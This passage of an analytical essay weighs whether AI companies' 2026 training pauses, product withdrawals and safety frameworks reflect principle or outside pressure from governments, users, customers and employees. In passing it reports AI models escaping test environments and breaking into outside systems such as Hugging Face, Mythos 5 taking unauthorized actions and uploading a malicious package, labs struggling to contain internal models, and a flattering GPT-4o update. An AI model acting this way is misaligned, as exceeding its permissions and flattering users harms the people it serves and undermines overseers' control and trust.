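To get the controls lifted, Anthropic committed to detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on standards for current and future releases, and reporting malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing them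 and gave Anthropic no right to a hearing.

Some of Anthropic's next steps are no better evidence of its caution than the compelled shutdown. Anthropic still described the technique as routine defensive work when it agreed to block it, so the new filter reflects the government's wishes more than the company's own fears. In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained his renewed trust in the company to Axios (2026): "They've done what we asked."

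OpenAI said publicly that its next release also followed a government request. In late June it offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, an arrangement that closely resembled Anthropic's program for Mythos.

### Pauses in training

Decisions about training are harder to judge than decisions about products, because customers don't notice when a company stops training a model they have never used.

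On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks. Its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI hadn't noticed at the time. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning and that the company's largest planned training run remained on hold. OpenAI said it had used the time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, according to The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety*.

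OpenAI's reason for stopping is specific and believable, but an unprincipled company would have had much the same reason, because another escape could have damaged its systems or led to lawsuits. The hold on the largest run is somewhat better evidence that OpenAI acted on principle, because it lasted beyond the immediate repairs.

Anthropic disclosed a similar pause about two weeks later. It had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a British government test. Fortune (2026) noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to look responsible.

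Anthropic's decision in November to delay training its next model was different because, by the company's account, no incident prompted it. Amodei announced on November 30 that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, would begin in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic planned to use the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human intentions and values. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, so its safety framework probably didn't require the delay.

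The company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It has also begun an experiment in which it will wait 14 days before using each model that "advances the frontier" in research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as a first step toward a speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself.

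According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff from other work to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. Investors didn't seem worried, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. But Amodei's essay covered much besides the delay, and one morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors expected the delay to cost.

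### How much the delay slows AI

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the six weeks will make very little difference to when dangerous abilities arrive. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median estimates.

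| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The group estimates that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay's length. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

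The estimate is so low largely because research continues during the delay. A run that starts six weeks late can use whatever methods researchers discover in those weeks, and the chips reserved for it can run other experiments. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new model and directly limits the use of AI to speed up research.

The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force throughout "takeoff", the period when AI rapidly accelerates its own development, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment. The estimates for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. All these figures are medians of wide ranges. A competitor without a waiting period could still reach the milestones first.

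The group also favors a much longer slowdown than Amodei does. It wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. Its judgment of what counts as enough is therefore best treated separately from its estimates.

If the estimate for the training delay is roughly right, Anthropic may have given up only a few days of its lead, although the January model may still reach customers weeks late. Continued research reduces the delay's effect on both the company's competitive position and dangerous capabilities. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes the weights much harder to steal, a benefit that the estimate doesn't measure.

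### Whether outsiders can verify a delay

Outsiders can easily check the pause on releases, because they would notice a new model on sale. They can't check the training delay this way, because Anthropic announced that a November run had moved to January only after the original date had passed, and there is no earlier public schedule to compare with the announcement.

Readers raised this problem in comments on a post on the forum LessWrong, StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. One asked whether the delay might be safety-washing, which means presenting ordinary or self-interested conduct as a safety measure. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to spend the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement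 as cover to keep racing.

That reply is a good argument against an outright lie, since many employees would know. It is a weaker argument against the possibility that the delay was real but convenient. Checking this would require the schedule from before the decision and records of how Anthropic used the chips afterwards, both of which METR's team inside the company might be able to examine. The passage announcing the delay also sets no measurable standard that Anthropic must meet before training starts, so a January start won't by itself show that the work succeeded.

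### Consumer products

Companies have also withdrawn or limited consumer products for reasons largely unrelated to catastrophic risk. The public record is often clearer in these cases because users notice the change immediately.

| Decision | Stated reason | Who bore the cost | Did rivals offer the same? | Reversed? | Government or legal pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** rolled back an update to GPT-4o from April 28, 2025, three days after releasing it | The model had become too flattering and agreeable | Mainly OpenAI, which lost an update | Other chatbots also flattered users to some extent | No | None known |
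| **Character.AI** announced on October 29, 2025, that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by November 25 | Concerns from regulators and others about the effects on teenagers | The company and its teenage users | Yes, many chatbots accepted teenagers | No | Lawsuits from families and a federal inquiry, but no order |
| **OpenAI** announced on March 24, 2026, that it would close its Sora video app | A need to focus as demand for computing power grew | Users and business partners | Yes, including Google | No | None that required closure |
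| **xAI** limited Grok's image tools on X to paying users on January 9, 2026, then blocked sexualized edits of real people on January 14 | To stop abusive images | Some users, and xAI to a small extent | Leading rivals prohibited such edits | No, xAI tightened the first limit | Investigations in several countries, and blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia |

OpenAI closed Sora for commercial reasons. Generating video uses a lot of computing power, and OpenAI had more profitable uses for it. Critics had complained about deceptive videos and the use of copyrighted characters, but OpenAI didn't give safety as its main reason, and the commercial reasons are enough to explain the closure.

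Character.AI and xAI were responding to legal pressure. Character.AI faced lawsuits from parents who blamed its chatbots for harming their children, including one whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide. Its managers may also have been worried, but they acted about a year after that parent sued, and after federal regulators had started asking questions.

xAI's first limit was a particularly poor sign of concern for victims, because it left the tool available to anyone who paid. The company blocked the edits for everyone on X only as investigations multiplied. Even then, it was mostly catching up with rules that its main rivals already had.

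OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o is the hardest to classify. The company later admitted that some expert testers had felt something was slightly off before the release, but it released the update anyway, partly because users in a trial seemed to like it. Withdrawing the update may therefore have reduced use of the chatbot. But by April 28 people were publicly mocking the chatbot for praising terrible ideas, so a company that cared only about its product's reputation would also have withdrawn the update.

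## How users, customers and employees respond

Users reacted to OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in late February 2026 as quickly as they had mocked the flattering version of GPT-4o. The day after the agreement, Claude became the top free iPhone app in the United States, and Americans deleted ChatGPT from their phones about four times as often as the day before. This was the start of a large gain for Anthropic, but OpenAI's loss was much smaller than these figures suggest.

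### The weekend after the Pentagon deal

Most of the widely quoted figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how many people download and use apps. The figures in this table are all for the United States and come from Lee (2026), *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*.

| Measure | Change | Compared with | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT uninstalls | Up 295% | The day before | Saturday, February 28 |
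| ChatGPT uninstalls, daily average | Up 200% | The previous 30 days | February 28 to March 3 |
| One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store | Up 775% | The day before | February 28 |
| Claude downloads | Up 51% | The day before | February 28 |
| ChatGPT downloads | Down 13% | The day before | February 28 |

Some later reports misstated these numbers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Clash Over Military Use of AI* wrongly dates the 295% jump to Monday. Politis' *ChatGPT Uninstalls in US Surge 295% After DoD Partnership Announcement* gives the app a normal daily uninstall rate of about 9%, at which it would lose 94% of its users in a month. In Lee's account, 9% is the average day-to-day change in uninstalls.

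It's also unclear when Claude first overtook ChatGPT in downloads. Claude topped Apple's US chart on the Saturday, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, but that chart leaves out Android phones. Lee dated Claude's first lead in total US downloads to Monday, March 2. Three months later, *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), also for Sensor Tower, put Claude ahead from March 1 to March 5 and ChatGPT ahead every day since. Digiday's *How Anthropic's Pentagon refusal is paying off in downloads* reports that Similarweb, a competing firm, put ChatGPT ahead on March 1, with 312,210 downloads to Claude's 185,510. The two firms also disagree about whether ChatGPT's downloads rose or fell that day.

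A large percentage rise in a daily rate can involve a small share of users. Suppose an app has 100 million users and 100,000 of them normally delete it each day. A 295% rise brings that to 395,000, or 0.4% of users. If deletions then stay at three times the normal rate for two weeks, the app loses an extra 2.8 million users, or 2.8%. Huang found that ChatGPT's uninstalls peaked in the week of March 9 to 15, at about 200% above average, so people kept deleting the app for at least two weeks. But deleting an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

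ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times the size of Claude's at the time. If 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, the loss to OpenAI would have been small, but Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%.

By its organizers' own count, the QuitGPT boycott campaign had more than 1.5 million supporters on March 2, according to Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, and later more than 2.5 million. The second figure includes people who had canceled a subscription, pledged to stop using the app or only shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. Even if all of them had quit, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

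The website of the campaign to boycott ChatGPT seemed to count anyone who ticked any of several boxes, only one of which was "I cancelled my subscription", according to a reader's comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting ChatGPT*. The counter already showed 1.2 million around the time of the deal, so much of the total can't have been a reaction to it. Some supporters objected to other things, such as a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group that supports Trump. The organizers later claimed in *Raving Against the Machine* that they had 4.5 million supporters and that uninstalls had risen by "almost 600%", about twice Sensor Tower's figure.

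### What remained six months later

Apptopia, another analytics firm, estimates each leading chatbot app's share of daily American users. Claude's share was 1.5% in January and about 4% in February, according to the March 2026 issue of Apptopia's monthly brief, *Gen AI Chatbots*. It rose to 10% in March (April issue) and 13.1% in April (May issue). It reached 16.6% in July and fell to 14.4% in August, when Claude's downloads were 57% below their March high, as Apptopia reported in September. The rush of new users had ended, but Claude had kept most of its gain in share for almost six months.

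Many of the new users paid. *Claude移动端7月收入9720万美元，同比增幅近1200%* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, cites estimates by the firm AppMagic that consumers spent $7.5 million in Claude's mobile apps in January and $97.2 million in July. ChatGPT's apps earned $312.2 million in July, up only 28% since January.

Claude's website followed a similar path. Monthly visits rose from 203 million in January to 824 million in April and have stayed around 950 million since May (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*). The share of new users still visiting after six months rose from 25% to 45%. But Similarweb's data ended in August, so the 45% figure can include few, if any, of the people who joined in March.

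ChatGPT's decline mostly came before the deal. Its share of daily US app users fell from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February, with Google's Gemini gaining the most. It then lost about four more points by April. In June it rose for the first time in eleven months, according to Apptopia's July issue. The app passed one billion monthly users worldwide in May, so it is hard to describe the boycott as a commercial blow.

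In March, Apptopia thought the refusal accounted for little of Claude's growth. Claude had been climbing since late January, and Apptopia mainly credited a better product and campaigns to get people to install the app. Sensor Tower estimated that Anthropic spent about 13 times as much on advertising in the first quarter as it had a year earlier. OpenAI had also begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT early in the year, which gave users another reason to consider alternatives.

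The timing still suggests that the dispute was a major cause. Lee found that Claude's US downloads rose 37% on February 27 and 51% the next day, while downloads of Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute, rose 9%. Claude's daily users then grew by 167% in March. By April, Apptopia's head of research was calling the jump "a step function, not a trend line", which fits a sudden event better than gradual product improvements.

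Most of Claude's new users don't seem to have left ChatGPT. According to Apptopia's June issue, 65.8% of people using Claude's app in May also used ChatGPT's, up from 58.3% in January. If people quitting ChatGPT had driven Claude's growth, that percentage should have fallen. However, the overlap data imply that ChatGPT had about 18 times as many American app users as Claude in May, whereas Apptopia's daily-user shares imply only about twice as many. Claude's users may open the app more often, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference, so the rise in overlap is more reliable than the exact percentages.

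### Boycotts, sales and publicity

Boycotts rarely do lasting damage to sales. In July 2020, the chief executive of Goya, a food company popular with Latino shoppers, praised President Trump. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* used household purchase records to measure the effect on sales. Calls for a boycott dominated social media and the news, yet Goya's sales rose by 22% because people who supported the company bought more. Sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, and the boycott had no strong effect in heavily Democratic counties or among Latino customers. The overall gain disappeared within three weeks.

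Danye Wang and two colleagues found similar results when they tracked store visits and card payments at more than 500 companies between 2018 and 2020, following news reports of environmental or social misconduct. The loss was often less than one store visit a day, according to the University of Iowa's *Study finds consumers usually ignore attempts to make retailers behave* (2026), and visits almost always returned to normal within six weeks. In many places, new customers replaced those who stayed away. Wang cites Target as an exception because its sales fell after it scaled back some merchandise under pressure from anti-LGBTQ groups and have not recovered.

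Boycotts can nevertheless change what companies do. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, King (2011) studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005 and cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent ones win some concession. King finds that the direct financial harm from a boycott and the harm to the company's image through the media reinforce each other. A targeted company's share price fell by nearly 1% for each day of national newspaper coverage, according to the Kellogg School (2011). In the Institute for Policy Research's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King says the typical boycott has little effect on sales and threatens reputation more.

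OpenAI's experience largely fits this pattern. It amended the Pentagon contract within three days, when it could have lost only a small share of its users but was getting a lot of bad publicity. Altman admitted that the original announcement "just looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. Public criticism from Anthropic and pressure from OpenAI's own staff may have contributed to the amendment, along with the reaction from users.

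Claude's gain lasted months longer than Goya's, so it does not fit the pattern. One likely reason is that people who bought Goya beans in protest were already familiar with beans, while many of those who installed Claude were trying it for the first time. Anthropic had also recently made switching easier by releasing a tool that imports what another chatbot has saved about a user. If newcomers stayed because they liked the product, the refusal worked much like a very successful advertisement.

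That would make the trust premium a weaker reason for Anthropic to keep its promises. Claude's growth shows that a refusal can attract customers, but those customers might not leave if Anthropic later broke its word. In the best available test of this, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause training in the same week as the refusal, and users still joined in large numbers. Digiday argues that the public responded to "the fight it can see" and ignored the fine print.

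Measures of opinion suggest that OpenAI's reputation changed more than Anthropic's. Pulsar, which analyzes online conversation, scored how positively people discussed each company between February 20 and March 4. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100 after the deal, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. These scores reflect only people who post about AI companies, and they may be quite unlike the general public. A better measure would be a representative survey that asked the same people about each company before and after the dispute.

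Some specialists gave Anthropic little credit. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directs a robotics center at George Mason University, said Amodei "caused this mess". She argued that Anthropic had spent years overselling its models' abilities and was now warning the military not to rely on them.

People who dislike AI companies often keep using their products. In September, Apptopia cited a Pew finding that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, up from 37% in 2021. Yet more of them were using chatbot apps than a year earlier. Apptopia suggested that some opponents use the apps because they fear falling behind.

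### What business customers weigh

About 80% of Anthropic's business comes from companies, according to EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI*, so app downloads are a poor guide to most of its income. Corporate buyers also have more to consider than a person choosing an app. They need a model that does the work reliably, at an acceptable price, and that will remain available.

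Digiday used payment records from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, to present business adoption as one of the rewards of Anthropic's refusal. In March 2026, 56% of the organizations that paid for generative AI were paying Anthropic, up from 29% a year earlier, and 84% were paying OpenAI. Only the last few weeks of that year, at most, came after the refusal, so the increase mainly reflects decisions that businesses had already made.

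The two percentages add up to 140%, so at least 40% of these organizations were paying both companies. This is a sensible precaution. If a bank estimates a 3% chance each year that its AI supplier will be cut off for a month, and the interruption would cost $40 million, its expected loss is $1.2 million a year. Keeping a second supplier ready is worth up to that much annually.

A reputation for principle can make customers wary of relying on a supplier. After the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, customers that were also military contractors had to consider whether they could keep using Claude. In June, the export-control order cut off Fable 5 for everyone, for reasons unrelated to refusing a customer. A cautious buyer might admire Anthropic's conduct but still decide not to depend on the company.

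Replacing a supplier is also harder than it looks. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that putting a different model on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes much longer. A business that has built its procedures around one model has the same problem. Customers will therefore put up with a lot before they leave, which protects a company that behaves badly as well as one that the government has treated unfairly.

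Anthropic's business customers stayed with it in 2026. By the end of September, more than 11,900 of them had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, Sacra reports. Net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers who were already paying a year earlier now spent a total of about nine times as much. However, the five largest customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of the year. If even one of them began to see Anthropic as a risky supplier, that could matter more than a million people deleting an app.

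None of this shows that a reputation for safety wins contracts. Anthropic's models improved greatly during the year, and demand for AI that writes software was growing very fast, so its sales might have risen as much without the refusal. Researchers could get better evidence from the scoring sheets large organizations use to compare suppliers, which would show how much weight buyers gave to safety and whether it ever changed the winner. They could also ask buyers to choose between pairs of imaginary suppliers that differ only in price and safety record, and estimate how much more buyers would pay for the safer one.

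### Recruits and the "race to the top"

Employees can tell whether a company does the tests it describes in public, and the best AI researchers are scarce enough that their preferences matter to managers. Amodei's theory of how Anthropic improves the rest of the industry, which he calls a "race to the top", relies partly on this.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that the company's interpretability research had attracted recruits. He said he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down why they had chosen Anthropic. According to Amodei, rivals then built interpretability teams of their own. Anthropic lost its hiring advantage and had to think of something new, but he believed the industry as a whole was better off.

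Competition for employees could plausibly lead AI companies to adopt inexpensive safety practices. Suppose a company loses ten researchers a year because it has no interpretability team, and each costs $3 million to replace. A team that costs $20 million a year would save it $30 million. But recruits would probably not persuade the same company to accept a delay that would cost it $1 billion. Recruits also choose employers partly on what they can see before they join, so companies have more reason to copy a rival's visible research team than its careful but unpublicized internal testing.

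Amodei's own example is ambiguous, because Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, had done similar work at Google and OpenAI before Anthropic existed. Safety frameworks are an ambiguous example too. OpenAI published one about three months after Anthropic's, and Google followed in May 2024, but governments were asking for them at the same time. Britain had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and 16 companies promised frameworks at the Seoul summit.

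Separating the effect of recruits from that of governments would require companies' hiring records. If Amodei is right, the records should show that researchers who turned down a rival's offer mentioned a particular practice before the rival adopted it. Companies that compete with Anthropic for recruits should also have adopted the practice sooner than companies that don't, even when governments put equal pressure on both.

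If safety commitments attract safety-minded researchers, fewer of them should have accepted Anthropic's offers after February 24, 2026, when the company dropped its pledge to pause. This is hard to test because Amodei refused the Pentagon's demands two days later, which probably made the company more attractive to many of the same people.

If the researchers who care most about safety all go to Anthropic, its rivals have fewer people left to object when managers neglect safety. The economist Albert Hirschman made a similar point in 1970 about customers and members of organizations. Those who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and the organization then stops hearing their complaints.

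### Employees who speak out or leave

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that nearly 500 employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter called "We will not be divided" during the Pentagon dispute. They warned that the Pentagon was negotiating with several companies at once to obtain concessions. The signatories hoped the companies would hold out together, but OpenAI signed its contract.

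In July, a much larger group of more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They appealed to the government instead of asking their own employers to slow down alone, as one would expect if they believed that a company acting alone would fall behind. Signing alongside a thousand colleagues carries little personal risk, so the letter is better evidence of how common the worry is than of how strongly each person feels it.

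Some employees have gone as far as resigning and criticizing their companies publicly. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described a surge of public attention to AI risk at the time. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

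Robinson's criticism deserves particular attention because the job involved turning internal findings into public documents, a step outsiders can't observe. It is still one person's judgment of a culture, and people who leave a company on bad terms tend to remember its faults. It would be more useful to know whether OpenAI left out or toned down specific findings, which an embedded evaluator might be able to check.

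Coxon's resignation is harder to interpret, because some of the people who stayed were also very worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at above 10%, while considering current models low-risk. Colleagues who agree that the danger is serious can still disagree about whether they can reduce it more from inside the company. A resignation may therefore reveal more about where an employee thinks they can help than about how serious they think the danger is.

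On October 8, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, took a side in that disagreement with an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. If enough people followed this advice, companies would find it harder to hire skilled staff and might change their conduct to win back those who left. But if only the most concerned people left, they would lose their influence over decisions and their ability to see what happens inside. The advice makes most sense for employees whose managers already ignore them, but managers might also mind losing those employees least.

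On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

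The report doesn't establish what proportion of employees held these views, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. But neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, and pointed out that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Six days later, Amodei announced the training delay. He said no incident had prompted it. If that is true, his own employees may have prompted it. Their influence would have come from having seen the unreleased models, which users and customers had not seen.

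## How regulators and governments respond

Unlike users, customers and employees, governments can fine an AI company, inspect it or take its products off the market. A company that expects this has a reason to act first. A voluntary safety promise may persuade lawmakers that they don't need to pass a law. If they pass one anyway, they may copy the promise into it. Officials can also sometimes punish a company for breaking a promise it has published.

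### Promises that forestall a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains how an industry can use voluntary restraint to keep a law from passing. People who want a stricter law have to inform themselves, organize and lobby, which is expensive. The industry can therefore offer them less than the law would, as long as it offers enough that the campaign no longer seems worth the trouble.

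Suppose a law on AI testing would be worth $100 million to the public, and campaigning for it would cost $40 million. Companies can prevent the campaign by volunteering tests worth $60 million to the public. If campaigning cost $70 million, tests worth $30 million would be enough, and if it cost more than $100 million, the companies could do nothing and still face no law. But if campaigning were almost free, the companies would have to offer tests worth nearly as much as the law, and they might prefer to offer none and lobby against the law.

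The public doesn't necessarily lose from this. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's 1998 working paper, an earlier version of the article, proved that both sides can do better than if they had fought, because they avoid the cost of fighting. The result holds if neither side's lobbying greatly changes how effective the other's is.

The paper tested the theory on 17 toxic chemicals whose release regulation did not yet limit. From 1987, American factories had to report their releases, and by 1992 the total had fallen by 40%. Factories released less per dollar of goods shipped in states where two conservation groups had more members per person. The paper uses membership to measure the threat of regulation and adjusts statistically for the possibility that pollution itself affects who joins.

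In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency also asked companies to cut their use of these chemicals, with no penalty for refusing. Over the next three years emissions of these chemicals fell by 42%, while emissions of the other chemicals in the register fell by 22%. All this fits the theory, but conservationists are also customers and neighbors, so companies may have feared them for reasons other than new laws.

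The theory fits AI less well because it assumes that voluntary measures are binding, like cleaner equipment built into a factory. An AI company can rewrite its safety framework once lawmakers lose interest. The public may then have given up a law in return for a promise that lasts only while lawmakers are threatening to act. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, one reason it gave was that American politics had turned toward competitiveness.

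### From company policy to statute

Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have borrowed the idea of a safety framework. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow one. The required contents closely resemble the companies' earlier policies. A developer must describe its thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, the safeguards tied to them, its use of outside assessors, its security for model weights and how it manages risks from models used only by its own staff. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but it lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards.

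In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that was stricter than California's law. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply, and its safety chapter calls for a framework and a report on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Refusing doesn't exempt a company from the law. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects companies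 either to sign or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applies from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| **Deadline for reporting serious incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
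| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Who enforces it** | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office |

By copying the companies' policies, lawmakers got rules that the industry had already tried and could hardly call impossible. They also let the companies decide much of what the law would require of them. A developer can comply with the California law by faithfully following its own thresholds, even if those thresholds are weak.

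### What a broken promise now costs

In California, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own safety framework, even if no harm results. It also breaks the law if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum penalty of $1 million is about ten minutes' revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.5 billion. The California penalty would hardly deter the company in the earlier example from quietly dropping a safeguard to gain $50 million, though the publicity from a lawsuit might.

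Vague wording makes violations hard to prove. In February 2026 Fortune reported that The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behavior, and that these were missing. OpenAI said it had complied because the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, but it conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

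A company can also change its promise. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so only the current text is enforceable. In December 2025, Anthropic separated its legal duties from its ambitions by publishing a compliance framework for the California law and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still covers what the company writes outside the compliance framework. But Anthropic's public claim in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research would be hard to punish, because its private estimate was just under a twofold speedup.

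Older laws apply too. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating an earlier order about its privacy promises. Investors can sue a listed company, which Anthropic now is, over false statements that affected its share price. American courts usually dismiss such claims if the statement was a vague aspiration. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to replace "we will test every model for four weeks" with "we take testing seriously", which gives outsiders much less information.

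### Why a weak rule can lower safety

The laws copied from company frameworks apply to developers. Some policymakers would rather regulate particular uses, such as a hospital's diagnostic tool, and leave the underlying model unregulated. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) showed how this approach could make the finished product less safe.

In one economic model, a general developer brings an AI model to some level of safety, and a specialist, such as a medical software company, then makes it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product, but each pays for its own work. The simplest version of the economic model includes only safety.

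Suppose each unit of safety brings in 4, which the two companies split equally, and each pays the square of what it adds. If the developer adds *a* and the specialist adds *b*, their profits are

**Developer: 2(*a* + *b*) − *a*²**

**Specialist: 2(*a* + *b*) − *b*²**

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
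| Specialist's product must reach 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| Developer must reach 1.2 and specialist's product 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

With no rule, each company adds 1 to the product's safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. If the rule applies only to the specialist, the developer knows that safety will reach 1.6 without its help, so it stops spending on safety and makes a larger profit. The specialist then does all the safety work, and the product is less safe than it would be with no rule. A requirement below 1.5 would change nothing, because the developer would earn less if it left the work to the specialist. A requirement above 2 would raise safety but leave the specialist with no profit.

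Applying the rule to both companies makes the product safer and both companies richer. Each had been spending too little on safety because half the benefit went to the other. The rule assures each company that the other will do its share, so an honest company has a financial reason to want regulation.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated a developer with three specialists, considering performance as well as safety. A weak rule on the specialists alone lowered safety for two of the three. They found this effect in a wide range of cases, as long as the developer would have spent something on safety anyway and the specialist would have made a profit.

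The model assumes that a safer product earns more. That is plausible for a chatbot's everyday errors but doubtful for hidden dangers, such as help with biological weapons. If customers don't pay developers to prevent those dangers, developers have little reason to spend money on preventing them, so a rule on specialists can't reduce that spending by much.

California and New York have avoided the harmful case by regulating developers. The EU has avoided it for now because it has postponed many of its duties for high-risk uses until December 2027 or later. The United States would come closer to it if Congress overrode the state laws on developers and left only rules on how hospitals, banks and other businesses use AI.

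### Whether candor pays

Regulators depend on companies to report what goes wrong inside them. In 2026 four leading developers acknowledged that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Between July 30 and September 9 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which testers had told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their models, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

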